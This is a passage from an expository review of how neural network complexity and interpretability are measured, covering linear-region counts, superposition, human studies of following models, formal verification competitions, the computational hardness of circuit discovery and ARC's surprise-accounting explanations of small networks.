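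The two measures barely agreed on individual paths either. Their rank correlation, which would be 1 if both gave the paths the same order, ranged from −0.15 to 0.27 across networks and training conditions. For VGG8, an eight-layer network, adding wrong labels increased absolute deviation on almost every path but increased the number of regions on almost none.

An inspector may not need to treat neighbouring regions separately if they are nearly the same. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) reports that networks keep much of their performance when researchers merge regions into clusters. This fits Black and colleagues' suggestion that a feature might be a group of similar polytopes.

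Absolute deviation depends on which paths the researchers choose, and Gamba and colleagues offer it mainly as a check on region counts. It also measures only outputs, so it will be low even for a network that produces a nearly straight output through a complicated mechanism whose parts cancel out.

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, keep the idea of counting boundaries but concentrate on the neighbourhood of the data. Around an input x, they take a small ball, measure how much boundary lies inside it, and divide by the ball's volume. With one input, this is the number of switching points per unit of length. Because a slight change in a bias can move a boundary past a data point, they average over small random changes to all the biases. The local complexity is the average of this density over the data, and is approximately

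the sum over units of the average of ‖∇z(x)‖ · ρ(z(x)).

Here z(x) is the number reaching a unit before its bias, ‖∇z(x)‖ is how fast that number changes with the input, and ρ is the bell-shaped density of the randomly shifted bias. Units with no active route to the output count as zero. For example, a unit might have a weight of 1 and switch at x = 0, with random bias shifts of typical size 0.1. The density is then about 4 at x = 0 and 0.000015 at x = 0.5, so the unit adds almost nothing if all the data are near 0.5.

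Patel and Montúfar trained a four-layer network with 200 units per layer on 1,000 MNIST images. Late in training, the local complexity dropped and the network became harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to an image, although the number of units stayed the same. Patel and Montúfar also prove an inequality that links low local complexity to a flatter function around the data, but note that the relationship can be more complicated during training.

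Gamba and colleagues' objection still applies to this measure. The formula omits a unit's outgoing weight, so a boundary where the function barely bends counts as much as one where it bends sharply. Rescaling a ReLU can also change the local complexity without changing the function, because random changes of a fixed size move the boundary less when the weights are larger.

### One unit that can imitate any function

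In 1999, Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus proved that a network of fixed size can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if its units use a specially constructed activation function. *Elementary superexpressive activations* (Yarotsky, 2021) gives their theorem in full. For d inputs between 0 and 1, the network has 6d + 3 units in its second layer, each fed by its own 3d units in the first. This makes (6d + 3)(3d + 1) units in total, or 36 for one input and 1,953 for ten. Changing the weights can make the approximation more accurate without adding units. The activation function is smooth and increasing and levels off at 0 and 1, so a rough plot might not reveal anything unusual.

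A simpler version in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows how this is possible. The polynomials with fractional coefficients can be put in a single endless list p₀, p₁, p₂, …, and for every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 the list has a polynomial as close to it as desired. Let the activation function σ follow p₀ between 0 and 1, p₁ between 2 and 3, p₂ between 4 and 5, and so on, with straight lines in between. Then

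σ(x + 2i) = pᵢ(x) for x between 0 and 1

so one unit can imitate any continuous function of one input if its bias is set to the right even number. For more inputs, the proof uses a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov, which builds every continuous function of d variables out of additions and functions of one variable.

Yarotsky calls such activation functions superexpressive and shows that they can be familiar functions. Sine and arcsine together are enough, and so is the floor function, which rounds down to a whole number, paired with almost any smooth function that is not a polynomial. In the floor-function construction, the network divides the input space into small cells and numbers them 1 to N. A weight w turns the cell numbers into values a₁, …, a_N that have no exact whole-number relationship to one another. The network multiplies these values by a second weight s and keeps only the fractional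 parts. For any N target values between 0 and 1, some s brings all the fractional parts close to their targets at once.

For example, suppose the two values are √2 and √3 and their targets are 0.5 and 0.25. Multiplying both values by s = 24.395 gives fractional parts of about 0.500 and 0.253, and larger values of s can come closer. As in Boué's one-parameter formula, the digits of a few weights encode the whole table of outputs, so counting units misses this information, just as counting parameters does.

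Later work gave explicit sizes for these constructions. *Deep Network Approximation* (2021) introduced a single activation function that is simple to compute. According to *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* (2026), a network with d inputs that uses this function needs 11 layers of width 36d(2d + 1), which is 108 for one input. *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2026) extends the result so that the network also matches the target function's slopes.

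Yarotsky also shows that most activation functions in practical use are not superexpressive. With a fixed number of these ordinary units, a network's output can cross zero only a limited number of times. For example, ten ReLUs with a single input make at most 1,024 regions, and a straight piece crosses zero at most once, so no choice of weights can make the network follow a wave that crosses zero 2,000 times. For smooth units built from exponentials, such as the sigmoid, the limit follows from Askold Khovanskii's theorem bounding the number of solutions of equations made from such functions. The limit doesn't apply to sine because it crosses zero infinitely often, and a larger weight fits more of those crossings into the same interval.

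So these theorems give no reason to think that a ReLU in a language model contains many hidden functions. But they do mean that the number of units is informative only together with the type of unit and the precision of the weights. An ordinary ReLU network of fixed size can also imitate any continuous function if its input includes an encoded description of that function. *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* cites a construction of this kind by Bournez and colleagues.

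### More features than units

Ordinary units can also do more than their number suggests, through superposition. Suppose a network must represent three features with two numbers. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, at 120 degrees to the other two:

(1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2).

The network stores the active features by adding their directions. It reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU. If only the first feature is active, the three dot products are 1, −½ and −½, which the ReLU correctly turns into 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are active, both read ½ instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. In high-dimensional spaces, the number of directions that interfere only slightly with one another grows exponentially with the dimension.

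This example stores three features in two numbers but uses three ReLUs to read them. *Compressed Computation* (2025) similarly notes that early toy models of superposition mostly represented features and did little computation. For a count of nonlinear units, it matters more whether a network can compute more features than it has nonlinear units.

The number of nonlinear units can mislead. Suppose a network has ten on-off inputs, at most two of them on at once, and must detect each of the 45 possible pairs. The obvious solution uses one ReLU per pair, but another uses only 30, each assigned to a group of four inputs. The groups are chosen so that any three inputs appear together in exactly one group. Each ReLU adds up its four inputs and subtracts 1, so it outputs 1 if two active inputs are in its group and 0 otherwise.

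Any two inputs share exactly four groups. To detect a pair, average the outputs of its four ReLUs. If that pair is on, all four output 1 and the average is 1. If a different pair is on, at most one of the four groups contains it, so the average is at most 0.25. Thirty ReLUs therefore compute 45 features, which later layers can read linearly. Each ReLU contributes to six pairs, so no unit has a single meaning. A larger arrangement of the same type computes 3,321 pairs with 738 ReLUs, and when a different pair is on, the average is at most 0.1.

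*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives lower bounds on the number of parameters and neurons a network needs to compute with m features. The bounds come from counting the information the network must contain, much like the coding argument for parameters. If the task is to put m features into a particular order, there are m! possible orders, and each needs a different network. Specifying one takes log₂(m!) bits, or roughly m log m. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to m log m. A layer of n neurons has about n² incoming weights, so the number of neurons must grow at least in proportion to √(m log m). The same bounds hold for detecting pairs of features.

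They also construct networks for detecting pairs that come close to these limits, with about √m · log m neurons and m · log² m parameters. For a million features, ignoring constant factors, the bounds and constructions give ranges of roughly 4,500 to 20,000 neurons and 20 million to 400 million parameters. The features can therefore outnumber the neurons fifty times or more, but they cannot outnumber the parameters in this way. The parameter count is thus a more reliable ceiling than the unit count on how many separate things a network computes.

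Networks that learn such tasks may be harder to interpret than hand-designed ones. *Compressed Computation* trained a small network to detect all pairs with a limited number of neurons. The hand-designed solutions connect each neuron to only a few inputs, but training produced a dense solution in which every neuron contributes to every output.

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) also compares hand-made and trained networks with identical architectures, and lists the sets of units whose activity is statistically related. A hand-made network with two inputs, three layers of four units and one meaning per unit had 22 such sets for each of four groups of inputs. The trained network had between 24 and 220 per group. Some of the trained network's counts depend on the choice of statistical correction, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

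Someone who expects one explanation per unit may find too few explanations for what the network does, so researchers looking for features in large models often consider many times more candidate features than the model has neurons.

### Components with no natural unit

The counts for attention, gating and normalisation are ambiguous partly because there are several ways to write the same computation. A gated unit's multiplication of two numbers looks like one nonlinear operation, but

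xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

so the same unit is also two squaring operations and a subtraction. Attention over two tokens produces two softmax weights, but they add up to 1, and the first is just the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores. One could count two units or one. In layer normalisation, making one output linear while leaving the rest alone would mean using a different divisor for that output.

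Methods designed for ReLUs tend to leave out other components, some of them nonlinear. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff's path length ignores batch normalisation and pooling. Ignoring batch normalisation does no harm, because it uses fixed averages once training is over. But pooling that keeps the largest value in a patch is nonlinear, since max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x). They also linearised a transformer trained to translate German into English, and a path length that counts only its adjustable units leaves out the softmax in its attention layers.

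Region counts don't work for a component that multiplies, because its slope changes continuously and there are no boundaries to count. Absolute deviation still works, since it needs only the outputs. For a unit that squares its input, the area between the curve and a straight line is 1/6 when the input goes from 0 to 1, but about 0.00017 when it goes from 0 to 0.1. The unit is a thousand times more nonlinear on the wider range by this measure, so its contribution depends on the inputs it receives in use, and a count based on the architecture can't include those.

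## Does inspection get measurably harder as the counts grow?

Researchers have tested whether larger models are harder to inspect by having people follow models by hand and by running programs that prove properties of networks. They have also worked out mathematically how fast the search for an explanation can grow with a network's size. Larger models are often harder to inspect in these studies, but usually because of something more specific than the total number of parameters or nonlinear units.

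### People following models by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online and gave each a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network to work through. (A logistic regression uses a fixed curve to turn a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.) The models had two, three or five inputs and answered yes or no. For the logistic regression and the network, worksheets broke the calculation into single multiplications and additions. Participants then had to predict the model's answer if one input changed slightly. They could look at their earlier work but had no blanks for redoing the calculation.

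The table shows the share of correct answers among the 930 participants who passed an attention check and said they had tried their best.

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would get half the answers right in each of the first two columns, and the neural network result on changed inputs was not significantly better than guessing. These networks were far smaller than any in practical use. The one printed in the paper has two inputs, six ReLUs in two layers and 25 parameters, although the text describes a single layer of three ReLUs.

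Slack and colleagues tested whether difficulty rises with the number of operations a model performs on a given input, rather than with its parameters or units. In one of their decision trees, an input that passes through five branches takes 17 operations, and one that passes through ten takes 32. The tree is the same size in both cases, so only a count made for each input can tell them apart. Participants took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell with more operations only for decision trees. The other two types of model covered narrow ranges of operations that did not overlap, so the study cannot show whether the networks were harder because they needed more operations or for some other reason. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with any model that needs more than about 100 operations, but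 only their neural networks needed that many.

The chance of making at least one mistake grows with the length of a calculation. Someone who gets each multiplication right 99.9% of the time has about a 6% chance of getting through the 2,880 multiplications in ARC's 432-parameter network without a mistake.

An experiment with linear models gives a cleaner test of whether the number of parameters matters. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to guess a model's price predictions for New York apartments. One model used two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, and had three parameters including the constant. The other used eight features and had nine parameters. Only some participants could see the weights. On the ten ordinary apartments, the two models made the same predictions after rounding, so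 only the presentation differed.

In the first experiment, which had 998 people in these four groups, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model made the most accurate guesses. Those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model made the least accurate guesses, worse even than those of people who saw no weights. The paper's test statistics imply that the two-feature group's average error was about 0.9 standard deviations below that of the other groups, and the eight-feature group's was about 0.6 above. A repeat with 598 people and lower prices gave slightly larger differences. None of the models had nonlinear units, so they would all be equally easy to interpret if difficulty were measured by counting those units.

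Being able to follow the model did not help people catch its mistakes. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom, so they greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who saw the weights gave estimates closer to this price than those who did not, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, they pointed out the unusual apartments to some participants, and the difference almost disappeared.

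More recently, *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) found that the size of a simplified model, over a similar range, had no significant effect on how accurately people predicted a neural network's output. The study had 340 people use such a model to predict how a small network would classify wines or mushrooms. One group received a decision tree with two or three levels, another received a linear model with three or six non-zero weights, and a third received a mixture of the two. The model's form mattered more than its size. With the explanation in view, people using the tree classified 79% of mushrooms as the network did, compared with 66% for people using the weights. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute this partly to the mushroom data being less linear than the wine data.

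This need not contradict the apartment experiment. Participants chose between only two answers, and a rough idea of the most important weights may be enough for that, whereas guessing a price requires doing more of the arithmetic. The study also required only 20 participants per condition, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

Even within one type of model, some additions slow people down much more than others. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote sets of rules about which foods or medicines suited various fictional aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not stop for long. The table shows how many more seconds participants who answered correctly took with each addition to the rules.

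| Addition to the rules | Foods | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that appears more than once in the rules. Each additional concept added as much time as five or six extra lines, and the effect was significant for both foods and medicines. The length of the rules had a significant effect for only one of the two, and repetition had no significant effect for either. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept was written out in full each time than when it was defined once and then referred to by name, so a shorter way of writing each rule can be slower to use.

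A hidden unit resembles an intermediate concept, since the reader must work out its value before using it elsewhere. This is some reason to think that an extra unit burdens a reader more than an extra weight, but Lage and colleagues tested rules written in words, not networks. None of the additions to the rules significantly affected accuracy, possibly because participants had been told to put accuracy before speed.

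All these studies judge understanding mainly by whether people can work out or predict what a model will do. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that this ability is only one component of understanding. The explanations in its experiment highlighted part of a graph, so a participant could have learned to associate the highlighted shape with an answer without understanding the rule. Even when the explanations were fully correct, only some participants became good at predicting the answers.

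The results support the claim that following a model by hand gets slower as the number of steps grows, but only for models with up to a few dozen parameters. Beyond a few thousand steps, almost nobody will finish correctly, so a network with a million parameters is as impossible to follow by hand as one with a trillion. People inspect large networks with software, and these experiments did not test how well that works.

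### Proving what a network will do

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has some property for every input in a given set, or to find an input for which the property fails. Verifiers can handle far more arithmetic than a person can, and their main difficulty is ReLUs that might be on or off.

The tent function from earlier, T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½), is small enough to show the method in full. Suppose a verifier has to prove that T(x) is never above 1 when x is between 0 and 1. The first ReLU is on for all these inputs (at x = 0 it makes no difference). The second receives a number between −½ and ½, so its state is undecided, and the verifier considers two cases:

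- If the second ReLU is off, x is at most ½ and T(x) = 2x, which is at most 1.
- If it is on, x is at least ½ and T(x) = 2 − 2x, which is also at most 1.

With n undecided ReLUs, a verifier has up to 2^n cases to check, one for each combination of on and off units. In each case, it only has to check a linear function over a simple range. At a thousandth of a second per case, 20 undecided units would take up to 17 minutes and 40 would take up to 35 years.

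A ReLU is unstable if its input can change sign over the network inputs being considered. To find the unstable units, a verifier calculates a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each unit's input. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the unit never switches. If l is negative and u is positive, the verifier may have to split the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. A network with 10,000 ReLUs, 20 of them unstable, therefore has at most about a million cases (2^20), while one with 300 ReLUs, 40 of them unstable, may have about a trillion (2^40). This is why the number of unstable units usually predicts running time better than the total number of units does.

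Whether a unit is unstable depends on the question as well as the network. If the verifier only has to check T between 0.6 and 1, both ReLUs are always on and there is nothing to split. It also depends on how the network computes its function. Suppose a ReLU always receives a number z between 1 and 3, so that it is stable and outputs z. The expression

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, but uses two unstable ReLUs. A network can therefore become harder to verify without any change in its behaviour.

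Even the number of unstable units gives only an upper limit on the work. For any z, ReLU(z) is at least z/2. Using this for the second ReLU in T gives

T(x) ≤ 2x − 4·½(x − ½) = 1

for every x between 0 and 1, so the proof needs no cases at all. Modern verifiers use bounds like this first and split only where the bounds are too loose. Each split also tightens the bounds on later units, which may make them stable, and the verifier can drop a case as soon as its bounds prove the property. The full 2^n cases arise only when this almost never happens.

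### From 300 units to image classifiers

An early test of these methods involved ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its designers had trained 45 networks to replace a very large lookup table. Each network has five inputs, six layers of 50 ReLUs and five outputs, for a total of 300 nonlinear units and 13,305 parameters. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a verifier that splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only after repeated attempts to satisfy its rule have failed. They checked, for example, that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved many such properties for networks with 2^300 conceivable activation patterns, but some proofs took more than a day.

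Kai Xiao and colleagues (2019) approached the problem from the other side and trained networks to be easier to verify. They added a penalty for each ReLU of

−tanh(1 + l·u)

where l and u are the limits on the number it receives and tanh is a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1. When l and u have the same sign, their product is positive and the penalty is low. When they have opposite signs, the unit is unstable and the penalty rises. Xiao and colleagues first encouraged many weights to be zero, which was enough to make some impractical proofs feasible. Adding the penalty for instability then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. The penalty removes no units, so these gains are good evidence that stability can affect the difficulty of a proof even when the number of units is fixed.

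Verifiers now compete every year on shared sets of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 25 benchmarks, where the time limits for all the problems in a benchmark could total at most six hours. Verifiers earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The benchmarks still included ACAS Xu, along with VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

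A verifier still cannot necessarily prove everything one might want to know about VGG-16. A typical problem is to determine whether a classifier's answer stays the same when one particular image changes slightly, and some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only a single pixel. Most units may be unable to switch under such a small change. Far more units would be undecided if the problem covered every possible image, even though the network and both its counts would be the same.

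The entrants also differ in what they split. PyRAT, which came third in 2025, can split the input range for smaller networks and problems, and splits on ReLUs for larger ReLU networks. Dividing each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into ten intervals gives 100,000 boxes, and more units become stable as the boxes shrink. The number of boxes depends on the number of inputs and how finely the verifier divides them, so a network with few inputs can be manageable with this method even if it has many unstable units. An image with thousands of pixels would need far too many boxes.

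NeuralSAT, which came second, borrows a method from programs that solve logic puzzles. When a combination of on/off states leads to a contradiction, the tool records the cause to avoid other combinations that would fail in the same way. The developers of α,β-CROWN, the winner, report that a new technique more than halved both problem size and total running time on one class of networks used to prove that control systems are stable. Such improvements change how hard a given network is to verify, so any figure for the largest manageable network soon goes out of date. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest contest, which again compared the tools' speed and ability to handle large problems.

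Some tools handle larger networks by giving weaker guarantees. For example, NNV has a method that runs a network on samples and derives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. According to Kaulen and colleagues, this method handles larger networks and inputs better than NNV's exact methods, but it cannot rule out a rare failure.

### The cost of asking for an explanation

Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. No such algorithm is known for NP-hard problems, and most researchers believe none exists. An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly given the right evidence.

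In 2020, Pablo Barceló and colleagues used this theory to compare types of model by how hard it is to answer questions about their decisions. The models had on-off inputs and yes-or-no outputs. The researchers asked for the smallest number of inputs that must change to reverse a decision, the smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other inputs are, and the number of ways to fill in unknown inputs that lead to a "yes".

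| Question | Tree-based models | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse a decision | Tractable | Tractable | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of inputs that guarantees it | NP-complete | Tractable | Harder than NP-complete |
| Number of ways to get a "yes" | Tractable | Intractable | Intractable |

These results and those below rest on standard assumptions, such as that NP-hard problems are intractable. The first row shows why the number of parameters matters so little for a linear model. To reverse a decision, one calculates how far flipping each input would move the score towards the other answer, then flips the inputs in order, starting with the largest effect, until the decision changes. A computer can do this in about a second for a model with a million weights.

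ReLU networks are harder to inspect because they can encode logic puzzles. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) is 1 when at least one of them is. Two layers of such units can represent any puzzle that asks for values satisfying a list of "or" conditions. Finding an input that makes the network output 1 then means solving the puzzle, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

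Barceló and colleagues concluded that linear and tree-based models are more interpretable than neural networks in this sense, but that neither is better than the other for every question. A finer analysis also suggested that shallow networks are more interpretable than deep ones. They compared types of model and how the computation required grows within each type, so their results do not rank two particular networks by size.

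Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about circuits rather than inputs. Circuits are the parts of a network that carry out a behaviour. The paper defines a circuit as a set of neurons and the connections between them, and calls it sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are removed. They proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete, even for a single input. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class believed to be harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may be intractable.

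*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) sketches a proof that turns a question about friendships into a question about circuits. Suppose there are 1,000 friendships among 100 people, and someone wants to know whether any ten of them are all friends with each other. The proof builds a four-layer network of 1,102 neurons, with one for each person, one for each friendship, one input and one output. The weights and biases are set so that the network has a sufficient circuit of 57 neurons exactly when such a group exists. Those neurons represent the ten people and their 45 friendships, plus the input and the output. There are about 17 trillion possible groups of ten, and the number of steps needed by every known method grows similarly fast as the groups being sought get larger.

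A problem like this might still be manageable if the difficulty came only from some feature that stays small in practice. An algorithm that takes 2^k × n² steps for a network of size n is practical when k is small. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, that is about a billion steps, while n^k would be 10^30. Complexity theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm of the first kind, where only k appears in the rapidly growing part. ("Parameter" here means a chosen feature of the problem and has nothing to do with weights.)

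Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small sufficient circuit almost certainly has no such algorithm, even when all of the following features are small at once:

- in the network: the number of layers, the numbers of inputs and outputs, the largest weight and the largest bias
- in the circuit: the number of layers, the width of its widest layer, the total number of neurons, the numbers of inputs and outputs, the largest weight and the largest bias.

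The friendship network shows how this is possible. It always has four layers, one input and one output, and its weights and biases depend at most on the size of the group being sought. Only the widths of its middle layers grow with the number of people and friendships. The network's width and total number of neurons are not on the list because a computer can try every subset when the total is small. The worst-case difficulty in this proof therefore comes from having many neurons, which gives some support for counting them. The number of parameters also grows, so the result does not favour one count over the other.

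Several related problems remain intractable even when similar lists of features are small. They include finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, and finding a small set that changes the output when its activations are replaced with those from another input. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much. For the smallest sufficient circuit, no tractable algorithm can guarantee a result within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of it.

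Other questions about the same networks are easy. A computer can quickly list the neurons that are strongly active for every image in one set and weakly active for every image in another. It can also quickly find a sufficient circuit and one neuron essential to it. For example, it can put the 1,102 neurons in any order and remove them from the front of the list until the output changes. The neurons left just before that point form a sufficient circuit, and the next neuron removed is essential to it. A binary search finds such a point in about 11 runs, provided that removing every neuron would change the output. The circuit may contain hundreds of unnecessary neurons, but that may not matter to an inspector who wants a way to disrupt the circuit's behaviour.

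Adolfi and colleagues argue that this explains the mixed results of automatic methods for finding circuits. One well-known method tests components one at a time and removes each one whose removal changes the output little enough. It is fast, so it probably cannot find minimal circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding circuits with at least one essential part. Such circuits may include superfluous neurons and may stop matching the network on new inputs, as researchers have often observed. The explanation is plausible, but these methods could also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as a poor choice of test inputs.

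Worst-case results show that some networks are hard for every fast algorithm, but not that networks trained on real data are among them. The networks in these proofs have weights chosen to encode a puzzle. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, although they think the evidence so far is against it. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet their program settled many questions about networks with 300 units, and later tools handle much larger ones.

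The results also describe how difficulty grows, so they are little guide to the difficulty at any particular size. A network with 16 neurons has only 65,536 subsets of neurons, and a computer could test all of them on a given input in seconds. Complexity theory gives no reason to expect that circuits in a network that small will be hard to find.

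## How small can a network be and still resist explanation?

ARC has put substantial effort into explaining the 432-parameter network, which has only 16 units, but has not succeeded. The network belongs to AlgZoo, a collection that ARC released in January 2026 as a challenge for researchers who hope to understand large language models completely. The networks in AlgZoo have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and their tasks are easy for a language model. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

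Other researchers have explained the algorithm of a network about 500 times as large as the one ARC could not explain, partly because their standard for an explanation was less demanding.

### ARC's standard of full understanding

ARC accepts a mechanistic estimate of a network's performance as an explanation only if the estimate is good enough. If a network has to choose between ten positions, one can estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at the weights. ARC therefore grades estimates by surprise accounting, which adds up two quantities in bits:

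total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation measures how much the explanation relies on facts that could have turned out otherwise. Checking that a weight is positive adds one bit, because the weight could just as easily have been negative. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the network's performance would still be by chance once we know those facts.

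ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* uses the example of a logic circuit that has eight on-off inputs and always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs is given an even chance of producing FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds one bit of explanation. An OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, and the total to 107. The bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. Checking this adds another 22 bits but removes all the remaining surprise, because the OR of a value and its negation is always TRUE, so the total falls to 23 bits.

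ARC counts an explanation as full understanding if its total surprise is no higher than the amount of optimisation that selected the network. For example, if only one in a million random settings of the weights performed as well as the trained network, training would have supplied about 20 bits of optimisation. The amount of optimisation is hard to measure, but it cannot exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights. When a network has memorised unrelated facts, ARC accepts a lookup table as the explanation if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

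ARC also uses an easier test, in which an estimate must be at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC adds noise to the weights and averages the error over many altered networks. Even this test is hard to pass for a small network, because sampling takes so little computation. Running the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random inputs takes well under a second and gives its accuracy with a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points.

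### Ten parameters, region by region

The smallest network that ARC explains in detail has the same design as the 432-parameter one, but takes two numbers as input and has two ReLUs. B has two weights, and A and C have four each. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the network has to identify which number is smaller. It gets this wrong about once in 13,000 times when the numbers are drawn from a standard normal distribution.

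ARC first rescaled the two units so that the weights in B became 1 and −1. Let x₀ and x₁ be the two inputs. After the first input, one unit holds x₀ if x₀ is positive, and the other holds −x₀ if x₀ is negative. When x₀ is positive, the units after the second input are

ReLU(x₁ − p·x₀) and ReLU(r·x₀ − x₁)

where p and r come from the weights in A. In the trained network, p is positive and less than 1, and r is at least 1. If x₁ is below p·x₀, only the second unit is on. If x₁ is above r·x₀, only the first is on, and in between both are. Negative values of x₀ give three more regions in the same way, for a total of six.

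The network is always right in the four regions where only one unit is on. The other two regions contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes. There, the difference between the network's two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, so the network's answer changes where a₀x₀ = a₁x₁. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2,048, so in each region the network is wrong only in a thin wedge between the two lines. Together, the wedges contain about one input in 2π × 2,048, or one in 13,000, which is close to the measured error rate.

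The surprise of this explanation is:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the units, which works for any weights | 0 |
| Checking the signs of ten weights, and whether each weight in A is larger or smaller than 1 | 14 |
| Working out the regions from these facts | 0 |
| Checking which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| Checking that the coefficients agree to one part in 2,048 in two regions | 22 |
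| Total | 40 |

The calculation leaves almost no surprise about the network's accuracy, so the total surprise is about 40 bits. ARC considers this a plausible figure for the optimisation that selected the network, since training probably had to make the coefficients in the last step nearly equal. ARC did not measure the optimisation separately, so the claim of full understanding depends partly on judgement. The storage limit is 320 bits (ten weights at 32 bits each), which is too far above 40 to settle the question.

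The explanation also shows how to build a perfect version of the network by hand. With every weight set to 1 or −1, the units end up holding ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and whichever is positive shows which number is smaller.

### Where the method breaks down

ARC's next network has 32 parameters and four units, takes in three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC did not think checking every region of this network was enough, so it looked for approximate symmetries. A symmetry lets one calculation cover several cases. In the perfect two-number network, for example, reversing the sign of both inputs swaps the roles of the two units, so an analysis of positive values of x₀ also covers the negative ones. An approximate symmetry saves computation and bits in the same way, but introduces some error.

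ARC made two estimates of the 32-parameter network's accuracy, using different sets of symmetries, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. It thinks it more or less fully understands this network but is less sure than it was about the smaller one. The analysis again led to a better network, built by hand, that is 99.99% accurate.

The 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time. It updates 16 units ten times, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of updates. Its weights take up 13,824 bits. If there were more regions than that, an explanation that used even one bit per region would be longer than the weights, and so too long to count as full understanding. Such an explanation would also take far more computation than sampling.

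ARC therefore looked for circuits, as researchers do in larger networks. After rescaling the units, it found two that receive almost nothing from the other 14. ARC numbers them 2 and 4, and their updates are approximately

new h₂ = ReLU(h₂ + h₄)

new h₄ = ReLU(x − h₂ − h₄).

The sum of h₂ and h₄ is the largest input so far, or zero if every input has been negative. At each step, the old maximum moves into h₂, and h₄ records how far the new input exceeds it. If the inputs are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, then h₂ is 0, 0.5 and 0.5, h₄ is 0.5, 0 and 0.4, and the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9.

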